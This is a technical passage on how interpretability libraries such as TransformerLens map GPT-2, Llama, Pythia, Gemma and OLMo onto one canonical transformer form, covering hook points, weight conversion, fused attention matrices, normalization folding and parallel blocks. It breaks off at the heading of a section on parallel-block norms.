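# How interpretability libraries fit rotary embeddings, grouped-query attention, gated MLPs and mixture-of-experts into one transformer form

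## The standard transformer block and the places where models depart from it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its output. Researchers study the network's weights, which stay fixed after training, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes for each input. Much of this work uses open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download, and most of those models run on code from Hugging Face's Transformers library. Nearly all of them are transformers, stacks of similar blocks that turn a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a prediction of the next token. The details of the blocks and the code differ between model families, so interpretability libraries such as TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom published in 2022, map many models onto one canonical form, a standard layout of components, weights and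 names.

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the usual point of reference for that layout.

### One token through GPT-2

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks, each with 12 attention heads. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, it has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, accepts at most 1,024 positions, and uses vectors 768 numbers wide. This width is called d_model. Each head works in 768 / 12 = 64 dimensions, a number called d_head.

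Take the token $t_i$ at position $i$ of a prompt. One table, $W_E$, holds a vector for every token in the vocabulary, and a second table, $W_{pos}$, holds a vector for every position. GPT-2 adds the two:

$$x_i = W_E[t_i] + W_{pos}[i]$$

This sum is the initial value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every attention and MLP layer adds its output. This view of the transformer comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

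Each block begins by normalizing a copy of the stream. GPT-2 does this with LayerNorm, while most later models use a simpler operation, RMSNorm. *LENS* (2026) gives the two in matching notation:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - \mathrm{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\mathrm{mean}(x \odot x) + \epsilon}} \odot \gamma$$

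The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, γ and β are learned vectors, and ε is a small constant (10⁻⁵ in GPT-2) that keeps the divisor away from zero. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes LayerNorm geometrically. Subtracting the mean projects the vector onto the hyperplane perpendicular to the all-ones vector, and the division brings its length to the square root of d_model. RMSNorm skips the projection. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed it on the hypothesis that models could do without re-centering, and reported performance comparable to LayerNorm's with running times 7% to 64% lower, depending on the model. For a vector whose entries already average zero, the two formulas give the same result apart from β.

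Attention comes next. Each head $h$ multiplies the normalized vector $\hat{x}_i$ by three matrices of its own, which yields a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each:

$$q_i^h = \hat{x}_i W_Q^h + b_Q^h, \qquad k_i^h = \hat{x}_i W_K^h + b_K^h, \qquad v_i^h = \hat{x}_i W_V^h + b_V^h$$

The head takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and divides by the square root of d_head. These are the attention scores. A softmax turns them into positive weights that add up to one, the attention pattern:

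$$s_{ij}^h = \frac{q_i^h \cdot k_j^h}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}, \qquad a_{ij}^h = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}^h)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im}^h)}$$

Positions after $i$ must get no weight, so an early version of Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2* overwrites their scores with −10,000 before the softmax.

The pattern serves to average the value vectors. An output projection $W_O^h$ then carries each head's average from 64 dimensions back to 768, and the block adds the results to the stream:

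$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^h v_j^h, \qquad x_i^{mid} = x_i + \sum_h z_i^h W_O^h + b_O$$

Hugging Face's code arranges the same arithmetic differently. A single matrix, c_attn, produces all the queries, keys and values as one vector of 2,304 numbers, which the code splits into three. After the averaging, the code joins the 12 vectors $z$ end to end and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Ferrando and colleagues point out that slicing this matrix into one piece per head gives the sum above. The sliced version suits interpretability better because it shows each head's contribution separately.

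The second half of the block is a feed-forward layer, or MLP, with a LayerNorm of its own in front:

$$x_i^{out} = x_i^{mid} + g\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}_2(x_i^{mid})\, W_{in} + b_{in}\big)\, W_{out} + b_{out}$$

$W_{in}$ widens the vector to 3,072 numbers (d_mlp), the nonlinear function $g$ transforms each number separately (GPT-2 uses a smooth curve called GELU), and $W_{out}$ narrows the result back to 768. After the twelfth block, GPT-2 applies a final LayerNorm and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which is the transpose of $W_E$ rather than a separate set of weights. This gives 50,257 logits, one raw score per vocabulary token, which a softmax converts to probabilities.

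Since layers change the residual stream only by addition, its final state is the sum of the two embeddings, 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs and the attention biases. Ferrando and colleagues use this to split a logit into one contribution per component. Their equation leaves out the final normalization, whose divisor depends on the whole sum, so the split works on GPT-2 only if the researcher treats that divisor as a constant.

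### Reading and replacing activations

According to TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* page, extracting weights from ordinary model code is fairly easy, but extracting activations is much harder. In Hugging Face's early GPT-2 code, for example, the attention scores are stored in a local variable named w inside a function, and a few lines later the code reuses that name for the attention pattern. PyTorch, the underlying framework, lets a user attach a function to the input or output of any module (a self-contained piece of the network), but the attention scores are not the input or output of a module.

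A hook point solves this. It is a named place in the forward pass, the computation from tokens to logits, where a researcher can read or replace an activation. In TransformerLens' *The Hook System* it takes the form of a module that returns its input unchanged unless the user has attached a function to it. Reading the queries of block 0 takes two lines:

```python
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache("Marie Curie was born in")
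queries = cache["blocks.0.attn.hook_q"]
```

Replacing works through a small function. This one sets the output of head 7 in block 5 to zero, a standard way to test whether a head matters for some behavior:

```python
def silence(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 7, :] = 0
    return z

model.run_with_hooks("Marie Curie was born in",
                     fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.attn.hook_z", silence)])
```

The same mechanism supports activation patching, in which the researcher saves an activation from one prompt and inserts it during a run on another.

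The function above works only if the third axis of the tensor is the head axis. According to the comments in TransformerLens's *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, keeping track of dimensions is the biggest source of bugs in that code. The table lists the main activations by their names in HookedTransformer, TransformerLens's original model class, with their sizes for a single ten-token input to the smallest GPT-2.

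| Activation | Hook point in block 0 | Shape | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the block | hook_resid_pre | batch, position, d_model | 1, 10, 768 |
| Queries, keys, values | attn.hook_q, hook_k, hook_v | batch, position, head, d_head | 1, 10, 12, 64 |
| Attention scores | attn.hook_attn_scores | batch, head, query position, key position | 1, 12, 10, 10 |
| Attention pattern | attn.hook_pattern | batch, head, query position, key position | 1, 12, 10, 10 |
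| Averaged values, $z$ | attn.hook_z | batch, position, head, d_head | 1, 10, 12, 64 |
| Residual stream after attention | hook_resid_mid | batch, position, d_model | 1, 10, 768 |
| MLP before the nonlinearity | mlp.hook_pre | batch, position, d_mlp | 1, 10, 3072 |
| Residual stream leaving the block | hook_resid_post | batch, position, d_model | 1, 10, 768 |

### The same part under different names

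Scripts refer to hook points by name, so an experiment is portable to the extent that those names mean the same thing in every model. If "blocks.5.hook_resid_post" is the residual stream after block 5 in both GPT-2 and Meta's Llama, a researcher who has found something in GPT-2 can change the model's name, rerun the script and see whether the finding holds in Llama. Hugging Face's names do not allow this because they differ between models. The table lists the canonical names from TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* on the left, followed by Hugging Face's names for GPT-2 and Llama.

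| Canonical name | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| embed | transformer.wte | model.embed_tokens |
| blocks | transformer.h | model.layers |
| ln1 | ln_1 | input_layernorm |
| attn | attn | self_attn |
| q, k, v | c_attn (all three in one) | q_proj, k_proj, v_proj |
| o | c_proj | o_proj |
| ln2 | ln_2 | post_attention_layernorm |
| mlp.in | c_fc | up_proj |
| mlp.gate | none | gate_proj |
| mlp.out | c_proj | down_proj |
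| ln_final | transformer.ln_f | model.norm |
| unembed | lm_head | lm_head |

GPT-2 uses the name c_proj for both the attention output and the MLP output. Llama's post_attention_layernorm serves as the normalization before the MLP. Other families use other naming schemes. In Pythia, a set of research models, the blocks are at gpt_neox.layers, according to *auto matching hidden layers in pytorch llms*. Renaming alone cannot reconcile c_attn with q_proj, k_proj and v_proj, because c_attn is one matrix and the others are three separate ones.

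Even modules with matching names can return different types of object. Dumas (2025), in a paper on the *nnterp* library, reports that version 4.54 of Hugging Face's Transformers changed the layers of Qwen and Llama models to return a bare tensor instead of a tuple. This broke many interpretability experiments without raising an error, because `output[0]` now selected the first prompt in the batch instead of the hidden states from the tuple.

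Standard names can also be ambiguous. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* page, which documents the newer names in version 3 of the library, lists attn.hook_out both as the output of attention and as the equivalent of the old hook_resid_mid. In the notation above, the output of attention is what the heads add to the stream, and hook_resid_mid is $x_i^{mid}$, the stream after that addition. Both have the same shape, so confusing them would not raise an error.

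### Where later models depart from GPT-2

In a comparison of language-model architectures last updated in April 2026, Raschka notes how similar DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 still are in structure to GPT-2. That similarity makes a canonical form possible. But models depart from the standard block in many ways, and a single model usually combines several departures. For example, Llama 3 has rotary positions, shared key-value heads, a gated MLP and RMSNorm. The examples below come mostly from Raschka and from TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Analysis Guide*; those for parallel layers are from TransformerLens' *generalized_components.block module* page.

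| Part | In GPT-2 | In later models | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Learned vector added to the embedding | Rotary: rotation of queries and keys | Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma |
| Key-value heads | One for each query head | Several query heads share one | Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 3 |
| Keys and values | Direct projections of the stream | Compressed, then expanded again | DeepSeek V3 |
| Queries and keys | Used as projected | Normalized before the scores | OLMo 2, Qwen3 |
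| Reach of attention | All earlier positions | A window of recent positions in some layers | Gemma 3 (1,024 tokens, in five layers of every six) |
| Attention scores | No limit | Softcap: a smooth upper and lower bound | Gemma 2 |
| MLP | Two matrices | Gated: three matrices | Llama, Qwen, Gemma |
| Number of MLPs | One per block | Many experts, a few active per token | Mixtral, DeepSeek V3 |
| Type of normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | Llama, Gemma, OLMo 2 |
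| Place of normalization | Before attention and before the MLP | After each, or both before and after | OLMo 2; Gemma 3 |
| Order of layers | Attention, then MLP | Parallel: both take the same input | GPT-J, Pythia, Cohere |

According to Raschka, DeepSeek V3 has 256 experts in each expert layer, and nine are active for any one token. A small layer called the router selects eight of them, and the ninth is a shared expert that is always active.

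### Rewriting the model or wrapping it

A library can bring such models under common names by rewriting them. It supplies its own forward-pass code, with hook points wherever its developers want them, and converts the original weights to fit. TransformerLens did this with HookedTransformer, one configurable class for every supported model. According to TransformerLens' *Getting Started*, interpretability code keeps working when the user changes only the model's name, but the model code is hard to read. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026), written by the library's maintainer, adds two more serious drawbacks, which are that every new architecture took significant work to implement and that any divergence from Hugging Face's version could introduce bugs.

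The alternative is to wrap the original code. Hugging Face's modules still do the computation, and the library adds common names and hook points to them. Dumas's nnterp works this way, and so does TransformerBridge, which TransformerLens introduced in April 2026 and which uses a short adapter for each architecture. Wrapping preserves the original model's arithmetic, but it makes the library depend on code that other people change. Dumas warns that nnterp's access to attention patterns may break if a new Hugging Face release just renames the variable that holds them.

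## Loading different models into one configurable class

A single call, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")`, loads a model's settings and weights from Hugging Face into HookedTransformer. The source code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026) shows what the call does:

1. It replaces any short alias with the model's official name.
2. It reads the Hugging Face configuration and translates it into a HookedTransformerConfig, a set of fields that all supported models share.
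3. It runs a conversion function for the model's family, which renames and reshapes the weights.
4. It creates an empty HookedTransformer from the translated configuration.
5. It simplifies the weights algebraically, a step known as weight processing, and copies them into the new model.

The class covers only GPT-style models, which predict text from left to right. If the model's name begins with "t5" or "bert", the call stops with an error that points to a separate class. The class also rejects quantized models, whose weights have very low precision, except for 4-bit versions of Llama.

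### From configuration to code

Hugging Face's configurations use different names for the same quantities. GPT-2's configuration uses `n_embd` for the width and `n_head` for the number of heads, while most newer models use `hidden_size` and `num_attention_heads`. TransformerLens' `HookedTransformerConfig` always uses `d_model` and `n_heads`. For newer models, TransformerLens also maps `num_key_value_heads` to `n_key_value_heads`. If that setting is missing or equals the number of query heads, the model does not share key-value heads. The function `get_pretrained_model_config`, in the `transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained` module, returns the translated configuration. It also handles models that Nanda trained, which are less integrated with Hugging Face's tools.

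Some fields are sizes, which determine the shapes of the tensors. Others are switches, which determine what code runs.

| Field | GPT-2 | Llama 3 | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| positional_embedding_type | "standard" | "rotary" | How position enters the model |
| normalization_type | "LN" | "RMS" | LayerNorm or RMSNorm |
| gated_mlp | False | True | Two or three MLP matrices |
| n_key_value_heads | None | Fewer than n_heads | Whether query heads share keys and values |

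The class checks these fields when it builds the model and again when it runs it. During building, it chooses one of four normalization classes or none. During running, it handles positions in one of four ways. For "standard", it adds a position vector to the embedding, as GPT-2 does. For "rotary" and "alibi", it leaves the embedding unchanged because position enters later, inside attention. For "shortformer", a rarer design, it passes the position vectors to the blocks separately and never adds them to the residual stream.

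### Reordering the weights

The conversion function must produce tensors with the names and shapes that this class requires. The table compares TransformerLens's canonical shapes for one layer with those in a typical Hugging Face model that has separate query, key and value matrices and one key-value head per query head.

| Canonical weight | Canonical shape | Usual Hugging Face shape |
|---|---|---|
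| W_E | d_vocab, d_model | d_vocab, d_model |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | n_heads, d_model, d_head | n_heads × d_head, d_model |
| W_O | n_heads, d_head, d_model | d_model, n_heads × d_head |
| W_in, W_gate | d_model, d_mlp | d_mlp, d_model |
| W_out | d_mlp, d_model | d_model, d_mlp |
| W_U | d_model, d_vocab | d_vocab, d_model |

PyTorch's linear layers store weights with outputs along the first axis and inputs along the second. TransformerLens puts inputs first so that its code matches the formula $xW$. It also gives attention heads their own axis, so `W_Q[7]` is the query matrix of head 7.

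TransformerLens' conversion function for Alibaba's Qwen2 models, shown in *Coverage for transformer_lens/pretrained/weight_conversions/qwen2.py* (2025), is typical. It copies the embedding table to `embed.W_E`, then goes through the layers one at a time, with steps such as copying `input_layernorm.weight` to `ln1.w` and reading the query matrix. The same function also handles the older Qwen1.5 models, because Hugging Face gives both generations the same architecture name.

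Suppose the model has 12 heads of 64 dimensions and a width of 768. Its query matrix $W$ then has 768 rows and 768 columns. The first 64 rows belong to head 0, the next 64 to head 1, and so on, so dimension $d$ of head $n$ is in row $64n + d$. The conversion is

$$W_Q[n, m, d] = W[64n + d,\; m]$$

where $m$ runs over the 768 input dimensions. Row 130, for example, becomes dimension 2 of head 2. With einops, a library for rearranging tensors by named axes, this takes one line:

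```python
W_Q = einops.rearrange(W, "(n d) m -> n m d", n=12)
```

A plain `W.reshape(12, 768, 64)` would return a tensor of the expected shape, but with its entries in the wrong places. PyTorch would raise no error, and the model would run but produce nonsense.

### Splitting fused matrices

GPT-2's fused c_attn matrix needs an extra step, which is to split it into three equal slices. It has 768 rows and 2,304 columns. Columns 0 to 767 produce the queries of all 12 heads, columns 768 to 1,535 the keys, and columns 1,536 to 2,303 the values. The inputs are already on the first axis, the reverse of PyTorch's usual order, so the converter that the chip maker Cerebras publishes for GPT-2 transposes such matrices.

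GPT-NeoX, the architecture behind the Pythia models, also has a fused matrix, but in a different order. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.neox module*, its rows go head by head: the query, key and value of head 0, then the query, key and value of head 1, and so on. In a model with the same dimensions as the smallest GPT-2, rows 0 to 63 would be the query of head 0, rows 64 to 127 its key, rows 128 to 191 its value, and row 192 the start of head 1. These lines split both kinds:

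```python
# GPT-2: all queries, then all keys, then all values
W_Q, W_K, W_V = c_attn.weight.chunk(3, dim=1)
W_Q = einops.rearrange(W_Q, "m (n d) -> n m d", n=12)  # same for W_K, W_V

# GPT-NeoX: query, key and value of each head in turn
W_Q, W_K, W_V = einops.rearrange(
    query_key_value.weight, "(n c d) m -> c n m d", n=12, c=3)
```

If a loader applied GPT-2's rule to this GPT-NeoX matrix, after allowing for the transposed axes, the first slice of 768 rows would contain the queries, keys and values of heads 0 to 3. The loader would treat all of them as queries. Every shape would again be correct, so no error would appear.

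Two code-generation families use other layouts. GPTBigCode has a single key head and a single value head, so its matrix splits into unequal parts (TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.gpt_bigcode module*). CodeGen's rows form four partitions, left over from how its developers divided the model across processors. Within each partition, the values come before the keys (TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.codegen module*).

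| Family | Order inside the fused matrix |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | All queries, all keys, all values |
| GPT-NeoX, StableLM | Query, key, value of head 0; query, key, value of head 1; and so on |
| GPTBigCode | All queries, one key head, one value head |
| CodeGen | Four partitions, each with queries, values, keys |

### Folding normalization into the next matrix

If the conversion is correct, the new model computes the same function as the original. By default, `from_pretrained` then changes the weights in ways that should make them easier to interpret without changing the model's predictions. (In version 3, TransformerBridge makes this processing optional.) The formulas below follow the documentation for TransformerLens and its `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module.

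The first change concerns the learned scale γ and bias β of each normalization layer. They come between the residual stream and the matrices that read from it, so a matrix such as $W_Q$ does not show by itself how strongly a head responds to a given direction in the stream. Let $u$ be the vector after LayerNorm has subtracted the mean and divided, but before it applies γ and β. The next layer then computes

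$$(u \odot \gamma + \beta)W + b \;=\; u\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W\big) + \big(\beta W + b\big)$$

The right-hand side has the same form as a linear layer acting directly on $u$. The loader can therefore multiply each row of $W$ by the matching entry of γ, add $\beta W$ to the bias, and drop γ and β from the normalization. For example, with $u = (1, -1)$, $\gamma = (2, 0.5)$, $\beta = (1, 0)$, a single output with weights $(3, 4)$, and $b = 0$, applying γ and β before the weights gives $(3, -0.5) \cdot (3, 4) = 7$. The folded weights are $(6, 2)$ and the folded bias is 3, so the folded layer also gives $6 - 2 + 3 = 7$.

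In GPT-2, TransformerLens folds the normalization before attention into the query, key and value matrices of every head, the one before the MLP into $W_{in}$, and the final one into $W_U$. Some models, such as GPT-Neo, have no biases on their queries, keys and values, so TransformerLens creates zero biases to which it can add $\beta W$. It also changes normalization_type from "LN" to "LNPre", which selects a class that only subtracts the mean and divides. The division can't be folded into the weights because the divisor depends on the input.

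RMSNorm has no β, so only the scale γ folds into the weights, giving $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)W$. This folding is as exact as it is for LayerNorm, and it changes the normalization type from "RMS" to "RMSPre".

### Centering the residual stream

LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the residual stream, so that mean can't affect any layer whose input passes through a LayerNorm. TransformerLens removes it from the weights in two places.

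TransformerLens shifts the weights in the matrices that read from the residual stream so that every column averages zero. After LayerNorm the entries of $u$ sum to zero, so adding the same number $c$ to every weight in a column changes the output by $c \sum_m u_m = 0$.

The other is the set of weights that write to the stream: $W_E$, $W_{pos}$, $W_O$, $W_{out}$ and the output biases. TransformerLens changes them so that every vector they write has a mean of zero. To see that this is exact, write $\bar{x}$ for the mean of $x$ and $\mathbf{1}$ for the all-ones vector. Subtracting the mean from x does not change its variance, so

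$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x - \bar{x}\mathbf{1}) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)$$

The stream entering block 0 is now the original stream minus its mean. The first LayerNorm returns the same vector as before, so attention computes the same pattern and writes its original output minus the mean of that output. Since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, the stream after attention is again the original minus its mean. The same argument applies to every later layer up to the final LayerNorm, so the logits do not change.

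The argument fails for RMSNorm, which divides by the root of the mean square, and

$$\mathrm{mean}(x \odot x) = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \bar{x}^2$$

Subtracting the mean from RMSNorm's input shifts the vector being normalized and shrinks the divisor. Take $x = (1, 3)$, with γ equal to one and ε equal to zero. LayerNorm gives $(-1, 1)$ for both $x$ and its centered version $(-1, 1)$. RMSNorm gives about $(0.45, 1.34)$ for $x$ but $(-1, 1)$ for the centered version. Centering would therefore change the predictions of Llama, Gemma and every other model that uses RMSNorm. TransformerLens specifies that both bias folding and centering should be off when its folding function handles RMSNorm. Even a single RMSNorm is enough for centering to change a model's output. HookedTransformerConfig has a field, final_rms, for models that use LayerNorm in their blocks and RMSNorm at the end.

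### Centering the logits and moving the value biases

The centering of the unembedding rests on the softmax instead, so it works with either kind of normalization. TransformerLens subtracts from each row of $W_U$ its average over the vocabulary:

$$W_U'[m, t] = W_U[m, t] - \frac{1}{d_{vocab}} \sum_{s} W_U[m, s]$$

This centering lowers all the logits at a position by the same amount. Such a shift doesn't affect the softmax output, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same. After centering, a component that raises every logit equally no longer seems to favor a particular token. TransformerLens switches centering off for models that apply a softcap to their final logits, because the cap is nonlinear and turns equal shifts into unequal ones.

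The last default step concerns the bias $b_V^h$ that each head adds to its values. The attention pattern sums to one, so averaging the values leaves the bias intact:

$$z_i^h = \sum_j a_{ij}^h\big(\hat{x}_j W_V^h + b_V^h\big) = \sum_j a_{ij}^h\, \hat{x}_j W_V^h + b_V^h$$

The bias contributes the same vector, $b_V^h W_O^h$, at every position and for every prompt. TransformerLens sets $b_V^h$ to zero and adds these vectors to the output bias of the layer:

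$$b_O' = b_O + \sum_h b_V^h W_O^h$$

This step has to come after the folding of LayerNorm, which puts $\beta W_V$ into the value biases.

TransformerLens can also replace the matrices within each head, though this option is off by default. A head's output depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$ only through their product, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. TransformerLens takes the singular value decomposition $W_V W_O = U S V^\top$ and uses $US$ and $V^\top$ as the new pair, so $z$ has the same length as the head's output to the stream. The option treats $W_Q$ and $W_K$ similarly, which is valid only if no other operation, such as a rotation for position, comes between them.

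### Same predictions, different activations

Researchers who use HookedTransformer look mostly at activations, and processing changes several of them.

| Step | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Folding γ and β | Output of each normalization layer | Queries, keys, MLP activations, logits |
| Centering the writing weights | Residual stream and the output of each layer, which lose their means | Everything computed after a LayerNorm |
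| Centering the unembedding | Logits, by one constant per position | Probabilities, loss |
| Folding value biases | Values and $z$ | Attention pattern, total attention output |

For GPT-2, hook_resid_post in a processed HookedTransformer is the hidden state that Hugging Face returns for the same layer, with the vector's mean subtracted from each entry. A linear probe, which estimates a property as a weighted sum of the entries, can give different values on the two vectors unless its weights add up to zero.

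The same intervention can also give different results in the two models. Setting $z$ to zero for one head removes the head's value bias in the unprocessed model, but not in the processed model, where that bias is part of $b_O'$. The attention outputs therefore differ by the constant vector $b_V^h W_O^h$. They also differ when a researcher deletes an entry of the attention pattern without rescaling the rest, because the derivation above requires the pattern to sum to one. Both versions of the experiment are valid, but a paper that reports such a result should give the loading options.

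The equalities are also exact only if there is no rounding. HookedTransformer loads weights in 32-bit precision by default. At lower precision, rounding errors from processing can matter, so TransformerLens recommends from_pretrained_no_processing, which turns off all the processing steps. The loader automatically skips individual steps for some models. It skips folding normalization and centering writing weights for OLMo 2, which normalizes after its layers instead of before, and it skips folding normalization for mixture-of-experts models.

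### Gemma's scaled embeddings and shifted norm weights

Some differences between families are not visible in any tensor's name or shape. Google's Gemma models have two such differences, one of which is in RMSNorm. Most models with RMSNorm store the weight γ and multiply by it directly, but Gemma multiplies by one plus the stored weight, as Modular's *GemmaRMSNorm* documents. A stored value of 0 therefore leaves a dimension unchanged in Gemma, while ordinary RMSNorm code would erase that dimension. Conversion code can correct for this by adding one to each stored norm weight before any folding. Penzai, another library that rebuilds Gemma in its own code, does this in *gemma_from_pretrained_checkpoint*. The conversion function for OLMo 3, in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/pretrained/weight_conversions/olmo3.py* (2026), includes a note that OLMo's norm does not need the change.

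Gemma also multiplies each token's embedding by the square root of d_model, which is about 45 for a width of 2,048. A converter can build this factor into the embedding table:

$$W_E' = \sqrt{d_{model}}\; W_E$$

Gemma 3 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding by default, according to the documentation of the training library Forgather. The factor applies only to the embedding, so the converter must scale a copy and leave the unembedding unchanged. GPT-2 also shares one matrix, but weight processing changes $W_E$ and $W_U$ in different ways, so the two must be stored separately. For the smallest GPT-2, the separate unembedding adds 50,257 × 768, or about 38.6 million, parameters.

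### The cost of a single class

The main benefit of this design is that the same script, such as the earlier head-silencing function, works on GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. But a script that turns on `use_attn_in`, an option for editing the input to each head, runs on GPT-2 and stops with an error on models that share key-value heads. The error message recommends `use_split_qkv_input` instead. A script that reads `W_pos` works only on models that have a table of positions.

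A single configurable class is harder to read and extend. Newcomers to TransformerLens are advised to start with a separate demo, a plain implementation of GPT-2 with the same activation names. Some branches in the configurable class depend on particular models rather than general settings. For example, the constructor looks for "phi" in the tokenizer's name because the fast tokenizer for Microsoft's Phi models cannot add a beginning-of-sequence token. The constructor also creates a table of learned positions for every model without rotary embeddings, including ALiBi models, which never add those positions to the residual stream. The file that defines the class grew from 741 statements in January 2025 (TransformerLens, *Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%*, 2025) to 827 in May 2026.

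The conversion functions are short. Those for Qwen2, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 have 40 to 42 statements each. Supporting each model's combination of features is harder. The notes for OLMo 3 list normalized queries and keys, shared key-value heads, a mixture of sliding-window and full attention, RMSNorm, rotary positions with an extension for long texts, a gated MLP, and normalization after each layer. The shared class needs a working branch for every item, and the branches have to work together. In June 2026, automated tests ran only 14% of the OLMo 2 conversion function, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/pretrained/weight_conversions/olmo2.py* (2026), compared with 100% of the one for OLMo 3.

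These problems predate the current models. The library began as EasyTransformer, and by its 2.0 release in 2024 its file of model components had 18 classes and nearly 3,000 lines. Bryce Meyer, who had just become the main maintainer, split it into one file per class. Meyer reported in *TransformerLens 2.0* that users often complained about missing models and that many people did not know how to add one. It was also hard to ensure that a new model's logits matched Hugging Face's. Meyer listed three possible remedies: plugins for models outside the main project, configurations built from reusable parts, and a general wrapper around Hugging Face models. Meyer thought it very likely that none of them would be the eventual solution, but version 3 adopted the wrapper.

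## Parallel attention and the placement of normalization

GPT-2's block runs attention first and then the MLP, with a norm before each. Some later families run attention and the MLP in parallel, and others put the norm after a layer instead of before it, or in both places. These changes leave the weight matrices mostly unchanged, but they affect which hook points exist and what their values mean.

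In the table below, $x$ is the residual stream entering a block, $A$ is the attention layer and $M$ is the MLP, each including its output projection. $N_1$ and $N_2$ normalize a layer's input, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ normalize a layer's output.

| Layout | Examples | Stream after attention, $x^{mid}$ | Stream leaving the block, $x^{out}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, norms before | GPT-2, Llama | $x + A(N_1(x))$ | $x^{mid} + M(N_2(x^{mid}))$ |
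| Parallel | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, some Falcon models | none | $x + A(N_1(x)) + M(N_2(x))$ |
| Norms before and after | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 | $x + P_1(A(N_1(x)))$ | $x^{mid} + P_2(M(N_2(x^{mid})))$ |
| Norms after only | OLMo 2, OLMo 3 | $x + P_1(A(x))$ | $x^{mid} + P_2(M(x^{mid}))$ |

In all four layouts, hook_resid_pre holds $x$ and hook_resid_post holds $x^{out}$. The differences are in the hooks between them.

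People use "post-norm" for both the layout in the last row and that of the original 2017 transformer, but the two differ. The original normalized the sum, $N(x + A(x))$, which rescaled the whole stream at every layer. OLMo 2 normalizes only the vector it adds to the stream, so the stream is still a plain sum of contributions.

### The same weights in sequence and in parallel

A block with a stream two numbers wide is enough to show the effect of running the layers in parallel. Let every norm be RMSNorm with γ equal to one and ε equal to zero. The prompt has one token, so the attention pattern is just 1 and attention is a linear map. The MLP has a single neuron with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

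$$A(u) = (0,\; 6u_1), \qquad M(u) = (5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2 - u_1),\; 0)$$

The stream enters as $x = (1, 1)$, which RMSNorm leaves unchanged, so attention writes $(0, 6)$ in both layouts.

In the sequential block, the stream after attention is $(1, 7)$. Its root mean square is 5, so the MLP receives $(0.2, 1.4)$. The neuron's input is 1.2, the MLP adds $(6, 0)$, and the block returns $(7, 7)$.

In the parallel block, the MLP reads the normalized $x$, which is $(1, 1)$. The neuron's input is 0, so the MLP adds nothing and the block returns $(1, 7)$.

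In a parallel block, an MLP neuron can't use what attention writes in that same block, so only an MLP in a later block can respond to it. In a 12-block model, the longest chain of attention and MLP layers in which each takes the previous one's output as input therefore has 24 layers if the blocks are sequential and 12 if they are parallel. A mechanism made of an attention head followed by an MLP neuron can fit in one block of GPT-2 but needs at least two blocks of Pythia.

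### What happens to hook_resid_mid

A researcher could still compute $x + A(N_1(x))$ for a parallel block, but no part of the model uses that vector. In TransformerLens, `HookedTransformer` omits the hook for it, `hook_resid_mid`, when `parallel_attn_mlp` is true, and `TransformerBridge` omits it by using a separate class, `ParallelBlockBridge`, for these models. In `TransformerBridge`'s ordinary block class, `hook_resid_mid` is an alias for `ln2.hook_in`, the input to the norm before the MLP. That is the correct value for GPT-2 and Llama, but in GPT-NeoX the same location would hold $x$, the stream before attention.

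Code that assumes the hook exists can crash or return a wrong result without an error. Both happen in TransformerLens's ActivationCache, the object that stores a run's activations. `accumulated_resid` returns the stream at successive depths, and with `incl_mid=True` it looks up resid_mid in each block. A parallel model has no such key, so the script stops. `decompose_resid` returns the separate contributions that make up the stream. With `mlp_input=True`, it is supposed to list the parts of what the current layer's MLP reads, so it appends the current layer's attention output. That key exists on a parallel model, so the function runs but returns a wrong answer. In the example above, the parts would add up to $(1, 7)$, while the MLP read the normalized form of $(1, 1)$.

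Patching code can also fail silently. Suppose a script selects its hook points with a filter, such as every name that ends in "hook_resid_mid". On Pythia the filter matches nothing, so the model runs without any patch. The output doesn't change, and the researcher could mistake this for evidence that the activation doesn't matter.

Parallel models have no exact substitute for the missing hook. Replacing $x^{mid}$ in GPT-2 changes both the MLP's input and the stream that continues past it. In a parallel model, these changes require separate interventions. Editing hook_attn_out changes what later blocks receive but doesn't affect the MLP in the same block, and editing the MLP's input changes only that MLP's output. A study that compares GPT-2 with Pythia can use hook_resid_pre and hook_resid_post in both, but these hooks don't separate the effects of attention and the MLP within a block.

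### One norm or two in a parallel block

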